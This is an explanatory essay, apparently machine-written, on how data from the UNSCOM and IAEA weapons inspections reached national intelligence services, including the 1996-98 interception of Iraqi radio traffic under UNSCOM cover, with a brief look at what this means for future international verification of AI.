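# Leakage of Arms Control Inspection Data to National Intelligence Services: UNSCOM, the IAEA in Iran, and AI Verification

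## What weapons inspectors learn and why intelligence services want it

An arms control inspectorate is an international body that checks on site whether a state is meeting its arms control obligations. Its inspectors walk through factories, laboratories and military bases that the state would otherwise close to foreigners, and they leave with records of what they saw. The state's rivals want much of the same information for their own purposes, such as choosing targets for an air strike, and their intelligence services often supply the inspectorate with leads, equipment and staff.

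In the 1990s the United States kept some of the information collected through United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, as American officials later admitted. Iran has accused the nuclear inspectors who visit its sites of serving hostile intelligence services, a charge that remains in dispute.

### The two inspectorates

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council had the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) set up to carry out the inspections, and UNSCOM's chairman reported to the Council. Iraq consented on paper, but the former UNSCOM inspector Jonathan Tucker (1996) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that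 the Iraqi government first rejected the detailed inspection rules as an infringement of its sovereignty. It signed them on 14 May 1991 only after heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, is older than UNSCOM, and its access normally rests on a treaty rather than on terms imposed after a military defeat. It answers to its member states, mainly through a Board of Governors, and the most serious cases go to the UN Security Council. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements, cameras, seals and inspections for nuclear material. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. In Iraq, it handled the nuclear side of the work with UNSCOM's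 help.

### What inspectors collect

Inspection usually starts from a declaration, which inspectors then test against what they find. Iraq had fifteen days to list the locations, amounts and types of everything the Security Council had banned. To check that list, UNSCOM inspectors could go to any site, above or below ground, without notice. According to the United Nations, they also had the right to copy any relevant record, take photographs and video, conduct interviews, install monitoring equipment, and carry samples out of the country for analysis.

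After six years of inspections, UNSCOM had a detailed picture of Iraqi industry. Its departing chairman, Rolf Ekéus, described this information in a 1997 Arms Control Today interview, *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. About 150 cameras sent live pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Inspectors had tagged equipment that could have both civilian and military uses and entered it in a database, while specialists tracked the payments and transport routes behind Iraq's purchases. UNSCOM also tracked the senior scientists who had worked on the banned programmes.

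The IAEA's routine work is less intrusive but covers far more of the world. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Its inspectors also checked over 24,000 seals, and it bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

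Staff names are particularly sensitive. Iraqi officials at first declared that only 10 scientists had worked on their pre-war biological warfare programme. UNSCOM's analysts noticed that the declared organisation had top officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. According to Tucker, they eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. The list of names filled a gap in Iraq's declaration, but a hostile intelligence service could use it to choose people to recruit, follow or kill.

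Some facts are also very hard to get from outside. Western analysts studying overhead images thought the Iraqi uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya had little strategic importance, because it had no security fence and no visible electricity supply. Inspectors discovered only after the war that an underground cable fed it from a large substation several kilometres away. Iraq presented the Al Hakam factory as a maker of pesticide and animal feed, but a drying machine there suggested otherwise, because it could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size for a germ weapon that people would inhale.

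Inspectors have visas and a right to ask questions, whereas a spy trying to learn the same things would first have to get into the country and would risk prison or worse. Iraq had also agreed to let UNSCOM bring in equipment without hindrance and communicate freely by radio and satellite. An intelligence service may value that lawful presence inside a closed state as much as any single document the inspectors bring out.

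### Why inspectors and intelligence services need each other

Inspectors with the right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. In June 1991 an IAEA team in Iraq glimpsed trucks carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets for enriching uranium, but Iraqi officials kept the team out of the barracks where the trucks had stopped. By the time the inspectors got in, the trucks had gone. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York used American satellite intelligence to track the convoy to a military site at Fallujah and sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were driving out and chased them while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Without the satellite intelligence, the team would probably have lost track of the trucks at the barracks.

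Governments were reluctant to share intelligence with UNSCOM. According to Tucker, intelligence officials feared that sharing would expose their sources and methods, and UNSCOM's staff could not keep the classified satellite photographs for their own analysis. A loaned American U-2 spy plane partly solved this problem because UNSCOM could keep its film. But before each flight, UNSCOM had to tell the U.S. government which places it wanted photographed, so Washington also learned what currently interested the inspectors. This disclosure was a practical necessity, not an abuse, and it shows how hard it is to accept help from an intelligence service without giving it information.

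According to Tucker, several governments helped the inspectors because they thought the UN presence was the only way to eliminate Iraq's remaining weapons. I see no reason to doubt that this was a real motive.

Intelligence services also had another reason for interest, because UNSCOM soon had information to offer in return. Arms Control Today quotes Ekéus as saying that intelligence had grown from a "mere trickle to a broad stream", and that UNSCOM was now better informed about most aspects of Iraq's weapons activities than any individual government. Ekéus was leaving as chairman and had reason to praise UNSCOM, but Tucker had written a year earlier that expertise on Iraq's weapons was moving from the national agencies to the United Nations. If they were right, the services that had once supplied UNSCOM with intelligence now had good reason to seek it from UNSCOM.

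### Leakage and its four routes

From here on, "leakage" means that a national intelligence service uses inspection data or access for a purpose outside the inspectorate's mandate, whether or not the inspectorate knows. It can happen by four routes, each shown here with a fictional example.

- Officials of the inspectorate share more than the mandate allows. A chief inspector, grateful for a tip about a missile store, sends the service that supplied it a floor plan of the officers' quarters next door.
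- An insider answers to a government. A chemist on loan from a defence laboratory finishes the official report and then writes a longer one for the ministry at home.
- Equipment has a hidden second function. A donated air-sampling station measures factory fumes as promised and also records military radio traffic.
- An outsider steals or intercepts the data. A foreign service with nobody inside the inspectorate breaks into its mail server and copies the photographs of a laboratory.

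Deliberate over-sharing is the only kind of leakage that requires a decision by the inspectorate's own officials. The other kinds can happen without the inspectorate's leaders noticing, so even a sincere denial from them does not rule out a leak.

Divided loyalty was a familiar problem at the United Nations well before anyone accused UNSCOM of spying. UNSCOM's inspectors had instructions neither to seek nor to accept orders from any outside government, but Tucker believed national interests coloured the thinking of many of them, "if only unconsciously". The journalist Thalif Deen (1999) reported in *United Nations* that some of the highest UN officials received salary supplements from their home governments, a practice that Secretary-General Kofi Annan called illegal. Deen also cited an unnamed longtime staff member who said some officials were more loyal to their own countries than to the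 organisation. These accounts don't prove that anyone passed on inspection data, but they do mean that a rule demanding exclusive loyalty is weak evidence that officials are loyal.

The inspected state's own intelligence service can also benefit from leakage. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and infiltrated UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. When he met Ekéus, he recognised the UN interpreter as one of his own agents. Iraq wanted warning of surprise visits, and Tucker describes teams arriving at suspect sites to find them cleared out.

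Lawful reporting differs from leakage. An inspectorate exists to tell governments whether a state is complying, and its mandate specifies who receives its findings. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), for instance, went to the Board of Governors and in parallel to the Security Council. Intelligence analysts in many countries presumably read such reports, and a government that uses one to decide how to respond to a violation is using it as intended.

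Inspection data can leak even when it is transferred lawfully. UNSCOM sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 member states for comment, and some replied with useful intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out, which served UNSCOM's mandate. If one of those states had used the declared locations to plan an unrelated military operation, that would have been leakage, although nobody at UNSCOM had broken a rule.

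### Inspection as espionage: the Soviet objection

The fear of spying under cover of inspection is much older than UNSCOM. In June 1961 President Kennedy briefed congressional leaders on his talks with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about a ban on nuclear tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy told them Khrushchev's position was that there was no such thing as a neutral person and that control in such circumstances was a form of espionage. That November the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin told a UN committee that the United States wanted a "legalized espionage system", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961).

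Zorin, speaking for the Soviet side, accepted strict international control over disarmament itself, with inspectors free to go wherever their duties required, but objected to inspecting the forces that each side would keep. Khrushchev explained why in February 1962, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*. He argued that if the two countries disbanded a few divisions and in exchange opened all their remaining forces to inspection, an aggressor could place intelligence agents on the other's territory, study its defences, and then decide whether to go on disarming or to start a war.

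This argument has some merit, because a state has good grounds for suspicion when inspectors get more access than they need to verify its obligation. But a limit on forces means little if nobody may count the remaining forces, and the Soviet government had its own reasons for avoiding a count. In the same speech, Zorin said everyone knew that the Soviet Union led in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. The United States was in fact well ahead, and inspectors would have exposed the bluff.

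During the 1963 test ban talks, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, accepted limits on inspections to meet Soviet concerns about intelligence gathering, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Observers from the host country would watch the inspectors, special arrangements would cover sensitive areas, and half of each team could come from countries allied to neither side. The Soviet negotiators would still accept only two or three inspections a year, which Foster called too few. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August did not provide for on-site inspections and allowed underground tests.

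### Why the question now arises for AI

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed international verification of artificial intelligence, which would let states check one another's compliance with agreed limits on building or using powerful systems. No international inspectorate for AI exists, so its designers could still take the older cases into account. They would most need to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, whereas a rival with a photograph of a calutron can more easily recognise one but still has to build it.

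## How UNSCOM came to depend on governments for staff and intelligence

In the spring of 1991 UNSCOM consisted of four people in New York: its Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus, an American deputy, one staff member and a secretary. The deputy, Robert Gallucci, had come from the State Department and expected his own government to organise the inspections. Gallucci (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History Project*, recalled that many officials in Washington, particularly at the Defense Department, felt they had done their share by fighting the war. So he and Ekéus chartered a Romanian plane, hired bomb-disposal experts from private firms and bought insurance for them on the open market. The first inspectors travelled in Iraqi buses and sent secret messages in a code based on two copies of the same cheap novel.

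Yale University interviewed Gallucci and other UNSCOM veterans between 1998 and 2001. They were looking back, and most had their own work to defend, but they knew firsthand how UNSCOM got its staff, money and intelligence.

### Borrowed staff and donated money

The Security Council kept UNSCOM out of the UN's regular budget. Ekéus (2000) says in *Yale-UN Oral History* that he believed the United States and some other Council members did not want the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, to interfere in the inspections. This protected UNSCOM from interference by most UN members but left it relying on the few governments willing to help.

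Ewen Buchanan, who became UNSCOM's press officer in 1995, listed governments' contributions in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001). Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Britain, Japan and the United States gave cash. France sent gas masks and protective suits, Britain sent computers, Germany sent helicopters, and the United States sent laboratory equipment. Governments also supplied the professional staff and continued to pay them. The UN paid the accountants, travel clerks and secretaries, and gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

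Buchanan got his own job this way. UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for a departing colleague, and the Foreign Office offered Buchanan the post and a salary, although he no longer worked there.

UNSCOM's finances later improved. Under a 1992 resolution the United States transferred about $200 million in frozen Iraqi assets to the UN, and UNSCOM received roughly $60 million of it. That money lasted three or four years. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which soon exceeded its spending. Yet Britain kept paying Buchanan until UNSCOM closed in 1999.

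Lack of money therefore cannot fully explain the borrowing. Scott Ritter, a former U.S. Marine Corps intelligence officer, worked for UNSCOM as a UN employee until early 1994. When he returned in July 1995, the U.S. Defense Department paid him. Ritter (1998) said in *Yale-UN Oral History* that UNSCOM had tried to put him back on the UN payroll but that new UN staffing rules made this impossible. UNSCOM had to ask Washington to extend his contract every six months, so Washington could have removed him by refusing.

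The expertise was also scarce. Ekéus (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, said that six or seven countries provided almost all the biological weapons specialists. For long-range missiles he could turn only to the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. China declined to send missile experts. Ekéus thought it wanted to avoid exposing its own programme, since specialists who work together every day start comparing notes on how they did things at home.

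According to Ritter, the important posts on inspection teams went mainly to Americans and Britons. Buchanan also admitted to a Western bias, but pointed out that many governments had turned down UNSCOM's requests for staff.

### How a tip became an inspection

Soon after his appointment, Ekéus wrote to governments asking for everything they knew about Iraq's banned weapons. He remembered that only the United States answered at first, whereas Ritter, who arrived some months later, put the number of replies at about 35. Ekéus found that governments often selected or slanted their information to point UNSCOM in a direction that suited them.

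Gallucci said American intelligence agencies initially wanted to question any inspectors who managed to get into Iraq and out again, but had no intention of sharing anything sensitive. Within two or three months, they had begun to support UNSCOM. Gallucci thought the June 1991 chase after the Iraqi trucks had helped, because it showed that inspectors would act on a tip even when Iraq tried to stop them.

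David Kay, the American IAEA official who led that chase, explained how the tip had come about. The account in Kay (2000), in *Yale-UN Oral History Project*, makes it possible to follow the exchange in both directions:

1. Satellite photographs showed Iraqis burying large objects near the Tuwaitha nuclear centre just before the first IAEA inspection. As the inspectors left, the Iraqis dug the objects up again.
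2. An American photo interpreter remembered seeing the same odd shapes at a bombed site outside Baghdad. Nobody knew what that site was for.
3. Washington told the inspectors where the objects had gone but would not let them show the photographs to Iraqi officials. Kay heard that President Bush had made this decision personally. Kay had to find one base from a coded description that put the landmarks on the wrong side of the road.
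4. The inspectors photographed the objects on the trucks and identified them as calutrons.
5. American analysts now knew what the shapes were, and had good reason to connect the bombed site with a nuclear weapons programme.

The exchange worked as intended here, since the United States had helped to answer a question the Security Council wanted answered. But the answer also had military value, because an air force could use an accurate inspection report on a weapons site to decide which buildings to hit. Kay said the wartime bombing had missed much of the nuclear programme because planners did not know which buildings mattered. At Al-Atheer, a major weapons site, Iraq had made the main building look unfinished, so American planners left it alone and bombed the cafeteria and some storage buildings.

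As more material arrived, UNSCOM needed to store and interpret it. In September 1991 it hired Ritter to help form the Information Assessment Unit at UN headquarters. The unit's first job was to receive and organise the U-2 photographs and do basic analysis for inspection planners. UNSCOM's staff preferred the word "information" because, Buchanan explained, "intelligence" suggested that they were gathering material illegitimately.

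The unit sent its target lists through the State Department to the Defense Department, and an American pilot, formally under UNSCOM's command, flew each mission from Saudi Arabia. The film went to Washington, where American analysts studied it and sent UNSCOM prints and a written report. UNSCOM later brought in photo interpreters from other countries to study the film itself, but the US government, which paid for all the flights, still saw the pictures first.

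American officials at first showed their satellite photographs only to American inspectors. Ritter said that he and others rebelled against this, and that the United States eventually let UNSCOM decide which of its planners, including Russians and French, needed to see them.

### What governments learned in return

Kay thought it made sense to report back to the intelligence agencies. Their analysts had overhead photographs, a few intercepted messages and defectors' accounts, and they often misread them. If inspectors told them what was on the ground, their next tip would be better. "They feed you, but you also feed them," he said. He said he reported back on Ekéus's instructions, not on his own initiative as an American.

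Many of these conversations took place at Gateway, a secure facility in Bahrain run by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Officials there briefed inspection teams on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. According to Ritter, the inspectors' answers went to the four governments, whose analysts then sent their conclusions to UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit.

From 1995 UNSCOM had a similar arrangement with Israel. Israel had been giving the United States intelligence for UNSCOM, but American rules barred officials from passing it on unless they could confirm it from their own sources. It piled up unused, so Ritter pressed for direct contact. With the approval of Ekéus and the United States, he took rolls of U-2 film to Israel, where military photo interpreters searched them for signs that Iraq was moving hidden weapons. UNSCOM gained from the interpreters'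 experience in tracking small mobile targets, and Israel could study detailed pictures of a country that had fired missiles at it in 1991. Ritter recalled Ekéus warning him that UNSCOM would be finished if the contacts became public.

Inspectors also brought home what they had seen and heard. Ritter's teams noted vehicle number plates, who was in each vehicle and when a guard picked up a radio, because these details could reveal how Iraq moved its weapons. They watched the Special Republican Guard especially closely because Iraq used it to hide banned material. The Guard also helped protect Saddam Hussein, so anyone planning to overthrow or kill him would have wanted to know how it worked.

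Ritter admitted that his inspections yielded much information unrelated to weapons. He kept his full reports from most of his colleagues, partly because he expected the French inspectors to tell their government. But with the chairman's permission, he discussed the Special Republican Guard with Israeli, American and British experts, and he had "no doubt" that the information was valuable to their governments. This is first-hand testimony that sensitive information reached three national governments through an approved channel. Ritter did not say what they did with it, so his account shows only that leakage was possible.

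### The inspectors' secrecy pledge

UNSCOM's main protection against unauthorised reporting was a contract in which, Ekéus said, every expert promised to report only to him and to tell their own government nothing about the work. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekéus, who might send it part of an inspection report after removing sensitive details such as the names of Iraq's foreign suppliers.

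In practice the rule was looser. Ritter explained that UNSCOM could hardly borrow a missile expert from the American government and expect that person to tell Washington nothing. Ekéus therefore allowed inspectors to report to their governments if those governments were open with him about it. He hoped that governments with an approved channel would have less reason to use a secret one.

Inspectors could cite the pledge when refusing to answer their government's questions. But it could do little to stop those who wanted to answer, or who feared the consequences of refusing, because a government employer controlled their salary, promotion and next posting. UNSCOM could end an inspector's assignment, but that would only send the inspector back to the employer who had asked the questions. UNSCOM also could not know what inspectors said in private meetings in their own capitals.

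Ekéus thought most inspectors had kept the pledge, while Ritter said that everyone supplied by a government privately briefed that government, as did many of the academics and people from industry. Neither man could have checked. Ritter knew what he and his close colleagues had done, but he was generalising about everyone else.

Ritter also said that Russian embassy officials regularly came to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters to question Russian inspectors, and then briefed Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. He could have seen the visits himself but is less likely to have witnessed the briefings. Elsewhere in the interview, he cited American and British reports that Russia was helping Iraqi intelligence. He said "you didn't mind it" when a friendly government received such information.

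UNSCOM's other precautions also guarded against leaks to Iraq more than leaks to governments. Ritter gave his teams sealed envelopes that they opened only once the convoy was moving, so that nobody could warn the Iraqis where it was going. This kept the target secret for the few hours a surprise inspection required, but it did not stop an inspector from describing the site to Washington or London the following week.

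### Intelligence officers on the teams

Some inspectors allegedly worked for intelligence agencies while they were in Iraq. This is a more serious charge than answering questions at home after a mission, which does not necessarily make an inspector an intelligence officer.

Kay acknowledged that people had accused him and members of his teams of being intelligence agents. He replied that if intelligence means finding out what others are trying to hide, then every inspector was gathering it. That is a fair point, but it does not settle whether anyone on the teams was also taking orders from an agency. Kay said that weapons experts arrived from national laboratories without the IAEA knowing anything about them. He also took a Russian he knew to be a KGB officer into Iraq, and insisted that American and British officials brief the officer along with everyone else.

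Gallucci described how UNSCOM won the trust of American intelligence agencies. He reminded them that he still held his security clearances and that the U.S. government paid his salary. UNSCOM also made a serving American colonel its chief of operations and appointed enough people from NATO countries to reassure the agencies. Both accounts are first-hand and show that close ties to a government could help someone get a job at UNSCOM, but not that Americans on the first teams were spying for Washington.

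Ritter went much further in his memoir *Iraq Confidential* (2005), writing that officers from a CIA paramilitary unit had served on inspection teams from 1992 and that he had worked with them. He also described a June 1996 inspection in which UNSCOM tried to enter Special Republican Guard sites just as a CIA-backed coup attempt against Saddam Hussein was reaching its decisive stage. Ritter concluded that the CIA had meant to use the inspection to help the plotters.

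Ritter's statement that he worked with CIA officers is first-hand, though he had fallen out with his government by the time he made it. The link to the coup is his inference, drawn largely from the timing and from who was on the team. The choice of sites also has an innocent explanation. According to Buchanan, UNSCOM began inspecting Iraq's security organisations in 1996 because it believed they were hiding weapons documents. Ritter made neither claim in his long 1998 interview, but he refused to discuss UNSCOM's sources and methods there, so his silence is only weak evidence against them.

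### Pressure from Security Council members

Ekéus had always acknowledged that powerful governments tried to advise him. In his 2000 interview, he said that he listened to individual Security Council members but told them that only a joint decision could bind him. When a Russian newspaper reported in the mid-1990s that UNSCOM was helping the United States choose bombing targets, he protested and, by his own account, forced a retraction.

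In July 2002, five years after leaving UNSCOM, he spoke more bluntly, telling Swedish radio that the United States and other Council members had pressed for inspections of sensitive sites when an Iraqi refusal would create a useful crisis. He also said the Americans had wanted information beyond UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

These statements carry weight because Ekéus was himself under pressure and had little to gain from saying so. They are compatible with his earlier account, since he could have faced such demands and refused them. But his explanation of why Washington wanted a crisis is his own interpretation.

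### Why UNSCOM accepted the risk

In Resolution 699 of June 1991, the Security Council encouraged all member states to support UNSCOM's work with money and in kind, so UNSCOM broke no rule by borrowing experts and aircraft. It also could not rely on Iraq's declarations. Iraq had both biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but according to Ekéus it denied having either and declared about a quarter of its missile programme. Kay blamed Iraq, saying its decision to hide its weapons had made intelligence necessary.

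Inspectors also tried to limit the damage. Kay looked for other sources to avoid depending entirely on the United States and Britain, but France and Germany gave only a little and Russia gave less. Ritter said that when Iraqi officials told him a file concerned the president's security, he worked out with them how to get what he needed without exposing the rest.

These arguments justify accepting tips and telling governments whether the tips were right. They are less convincing for sharing information unrelated to weapons, and UNSCOM had no independent check on how much of it governments received. The 21 commissioners who were supposed to oversee the work met twice a year and, in Ritter's view, had no real say in operations. The chairman, who needed the same governments' help for the next inspection, decided how much to share.

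## The two listening operations run through UNSCOM

Between 1996 and 1998, UNSCOM's work in Iraq gave cover to two operations that intercepted Iraqi communications. One, which UNSCOM's chairman approved, recorded the radio traffic of the units hiding Iraq's weapons, and American officials later admitted that Washington had kept part of what it produced. In the other, according to the Washington Post, American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment without telling UNSCOM. The official admissions confirm only the radio interception, but they can seem to confirm both operations because accounts often merge the two.

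Most of the evidence comes from press reports in early 1999, and many of their sources had something to gain. *UNSCOM colluded with US* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post story, reported that some of Secretary-General Annan's advisers acknowledged he was trying to make UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, resign. Butler, an Australian diplomat, had succeeded Ekéus in 1997. Annan's office denied this the same day in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), and said he had "only rumours" about spying. American officials wanted to rebut the charge that they had misused UNSCOM. Ritter had resigned in August 1998 in protest at American policy, and the FBI was investigating him.

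### Why UNSCOM started listening

When Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and another elite force, the Special Security Organization, were hiding Iraq's weapons, according to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). UNSCOM responded by asking governments for better surveillance equipment and setting up a unit to study the concealment (Crossette, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, New York Times, 1999).

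Ritter came up with the idea of using radio scanners. The Washington Post's main account of the operation is Lippman and Gellman (1999), *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. It reports that on a trip to Israel, Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners that covered all frequencies and for recorders that inspectors could carry. Time also reported that Israel supplied the scanners, but the Boston Globe's story, Lynch (1999), *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, named the United States as the supplier. Both countries may have contributed equipment.

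Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions" in 1996. They were part of a campaign of surprise inspections that Ritter named Shake the Tree, described in the Frontline documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999). Ritter's team would arrive unannounced and provoke a reaction from the Iraqis. A U-2 would photograph any suspicious movement while inspectors on the ground recorded the guards' radio traffic.

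### From backpack to decoding centre

Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. They first worked out which frequencies the security services used, then recorded messages sent by the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and other bodies close to Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM could not break the Iraqi codes, so the recordings went by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States.

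Some recordings contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way, or orders to hide banned material. Because of the delay, UNSCOM learned this too late to act on it. The transcripts were still useful for understanding how the Iraqis hid things.

According to Lippman and Gellman, inspectors never had real-time access to Iraqi communications. Lynch reported that inspectors at their Baghdad headquarters could listen in on radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Both reports could be true if the Iraqis left some conversations uncoded.

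Time reported that British analysts had grown tired of digging through the thousands of hours of Arabic conversation the scanners collected, 99 per cent of it useless. The figure is probably a rough guess, but it suggests that very little of the traffic concerned weapons.

Ekéus and Ritter insisted that the United Nations was in charge at this stage. When Lynch asked whether the United States had run the operation, Ritter answered, "Hell, no." They were right about the collection, since UNSCOM decided when and where its inspectors would record. But UNSCOM had much less control over the recordings once they left Iraq.

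Ekéus had complained about this in September 1996, when he gave the CIA's director, John Deutch, a memo about three special collection missions that UNSCOM had undertaken since January. In the memo, which Gellman quoted in the Post, Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM "has been denied access to the data collected by these missions." The memo is some of the best evidence in the affair because Ekéus wrote it at the time and gave it privately to the official responsible. It means that American agencies were withholding results from UNSCOM about 18 months before the United States took over the equipment.

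Ritter told Lynch that if his team found information about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it." This may have been true of UNSCOM's own files, but by then a foreign agency had decoded the recording, and UNSCOM could not make it delete its copy.

### Weapons and bodyguards on the same frequencies

The forces hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so inspectors had no practical way to record only the traffic about weapons. For example, an order for three trucks to leave a barracks at night might be about moving missile parts or the president's luggage, and inspectors could not tell which until somebody had decoded the message.

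Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, made the same point on Frontline. He said that anyone who spied on the Special Security Organization to find weapons would pick up extra information and get closer and closer to Saddam Hussein.

Ekéus told the Post that in early 1997 he had warned members of the Security Council that tracking the weapons could also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. He told Crossette he had realised this could lead to charges of spying on the president. If his recollection is right, some governments on the Council knew about the risk nearly two years before the newspapers reported it. He did not say whether he had also told the Council members that the United States was withholding results from UNSCOM.

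### The American takeover

By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues had decided that the backpacks were too dangerous. Iraqi guards who searched an inspector would have found a recorder and an eavesdropping device, and might have treated the inspector as a spy.

In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automated equipment in fixed positions, which officials called "black boxes". The boxes monitored only the Iraqi frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. They relayed the traffic to a satellite uplink in a nearby country, which sent it to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where staff decoded it and translated it into English. According to Time, the NSA's computers also searched for key words to help filter out irrelevant conversations.

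The Wall Street Journal had described a similar route, citing an unnamed US official and another source. According to the Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, the Journal reported that the device sent intercepted messages by satellite to the NSA, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM.

Reporters disagreed about who installed the equipment. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), published in the Village Voice, compared their accounts. The New York Times had reported a single CIA spy, Time had reported several operatives from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, and the Wall Street Journal had reported one NSA device. Vest and Madsen suspected the Special Collection Service, a joint CIA and NSA unit, but they inferred this from the unit's usual work. The reports do agree that an American agency installed something in Baghdad in 1998.

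American officials also admitted that some inspection team members had been undercover spies. Their cover gave them "a protected presence inside Baghdad", according to the New York Times's *U.S. Spied on Iraq Under U.N. Cover, Officials Now Say* (1999). Officials told the Post, however, that no American on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels, a claim UNSCOM had no way to check.

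The new system was safer for inspectors, but it left UNSCOM with far less control. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Israel's codebreaking service, Unit 8200, had provided complete transcripts, while the NSA sent partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials also believed the NSA was deliberately slow to decode and pass on the material, to avoid revealing how good its system was.

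Before March 1998, inspectors collected the recordings themselves and could take them to three countries. If one agency returned an incomplete transcript, UNSCOM had a chance of noticing, because it knew what it had recorded and might have another agency's version. After that, the United States chose the frequencies, held the recordings, broke the codes and decided what was relevant. Butler and Duelfer could read what they received but had nothing to compare it with.

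American officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work. UNSCOM's staff became so suspicious that Washington arranged a visit to Fort Meade, where the staff could inspect the raw material. This was a real concession by the NSA, a secretive agency, but the visitors would still have had to trust it to show them everything.

### Ritter against Butler and the American officials

Ritter told Lynch that the United States had pressured British and Israeli intelligence to stop helping UNSCOM listen. He said the United States took control of the listening system in April 1998, with Butler's approval, and could soon run it remotely. He complained that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing on the results by the time he resigned in August.

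Butler denied that he had let the Americans take over an intelligence operation within UNSCOM. He told Gellman that he had never approved assistance that would serve a member state's own purposes. At a press conference reported in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), he asked, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies?" and answered, "Absolutely not!"

The American officials' own account supports Ritter on control. Two days after Butler's denial, they told the Post that the United States had taken over the operation and replaced the equipment. Butler may have meant that UNSCOM remained formally responsible, or that he had accepted the help only for disarmament. Either reading is compatible with the American account, but would not mean that UNSCOM still controlled the information.

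Ritter's claim that the United States was not giving any of the intelligence back was weaker. Officials said they had cut off only Ritter, partly because of his marriage to a Russian. The Justice Department was also investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel, and officials feared that this could give Iraq propaganda. If Butler and Duelfer were receiving transcripts that they could not show him, Ritter would have had no way of knowing.

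His claim about Britain and Israel is harder to assess. American officials said the change was for the inspectors' safety, and Time's report suggests that Britain was glad to stop. Ritter gave Vest and Madsen a slightly different account, saying that Britain withdrew because the United States would not explain how it would use the data. A British intelligence officer told them the withdrawal stemmed from lingering anger that the NSA had broken a secret UN code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia. Several of these reasons could have played a part, but only Ritter's account to Lynch says that the United States forced its partners out.

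Ritter also cited an Australian specialist who went to Baghdad in July 1998 to operate the new system. Ritter said the specialist took him aside in early August and complained about the huge volume of data and the lack of feedback on whether any of it was useful. By Ritter's account, the specialist thought the work was a massive intelligence operation that did not fit UNSCOM's mandate. A trained operator's opinion would carry weight, but Ritter is the only public source for it.

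Others also had reason to be cautious about Ritter's claims. He made his charges about CIA officers and the 1996 coup attempt in his book *Endgame*. Shenon (1999), in *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*, noted that the book did not document all its conclusions. The strongest evidence about the takeover therefore comes from the officials who had the least reason to admit it.

### Was the extra intelligence a by-product?

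American statements changed within two days. On 6 January 1999 a State Department spokesman, James Rubin, said that to his understanding the United States had never joined UNSCOM's staff in gathering intelligence "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) pointed out that, even so, an operation meant to find weapons could have produced information that Washington used for other ends. The same day, other officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of their mission.

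By 8 January officials were describing the extra information as a "bonus" that did not depart from UNSCOM's mandate. They confirmed that the United States had kept some of it, including material that might help destabilise Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they also said they had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request and blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its president.

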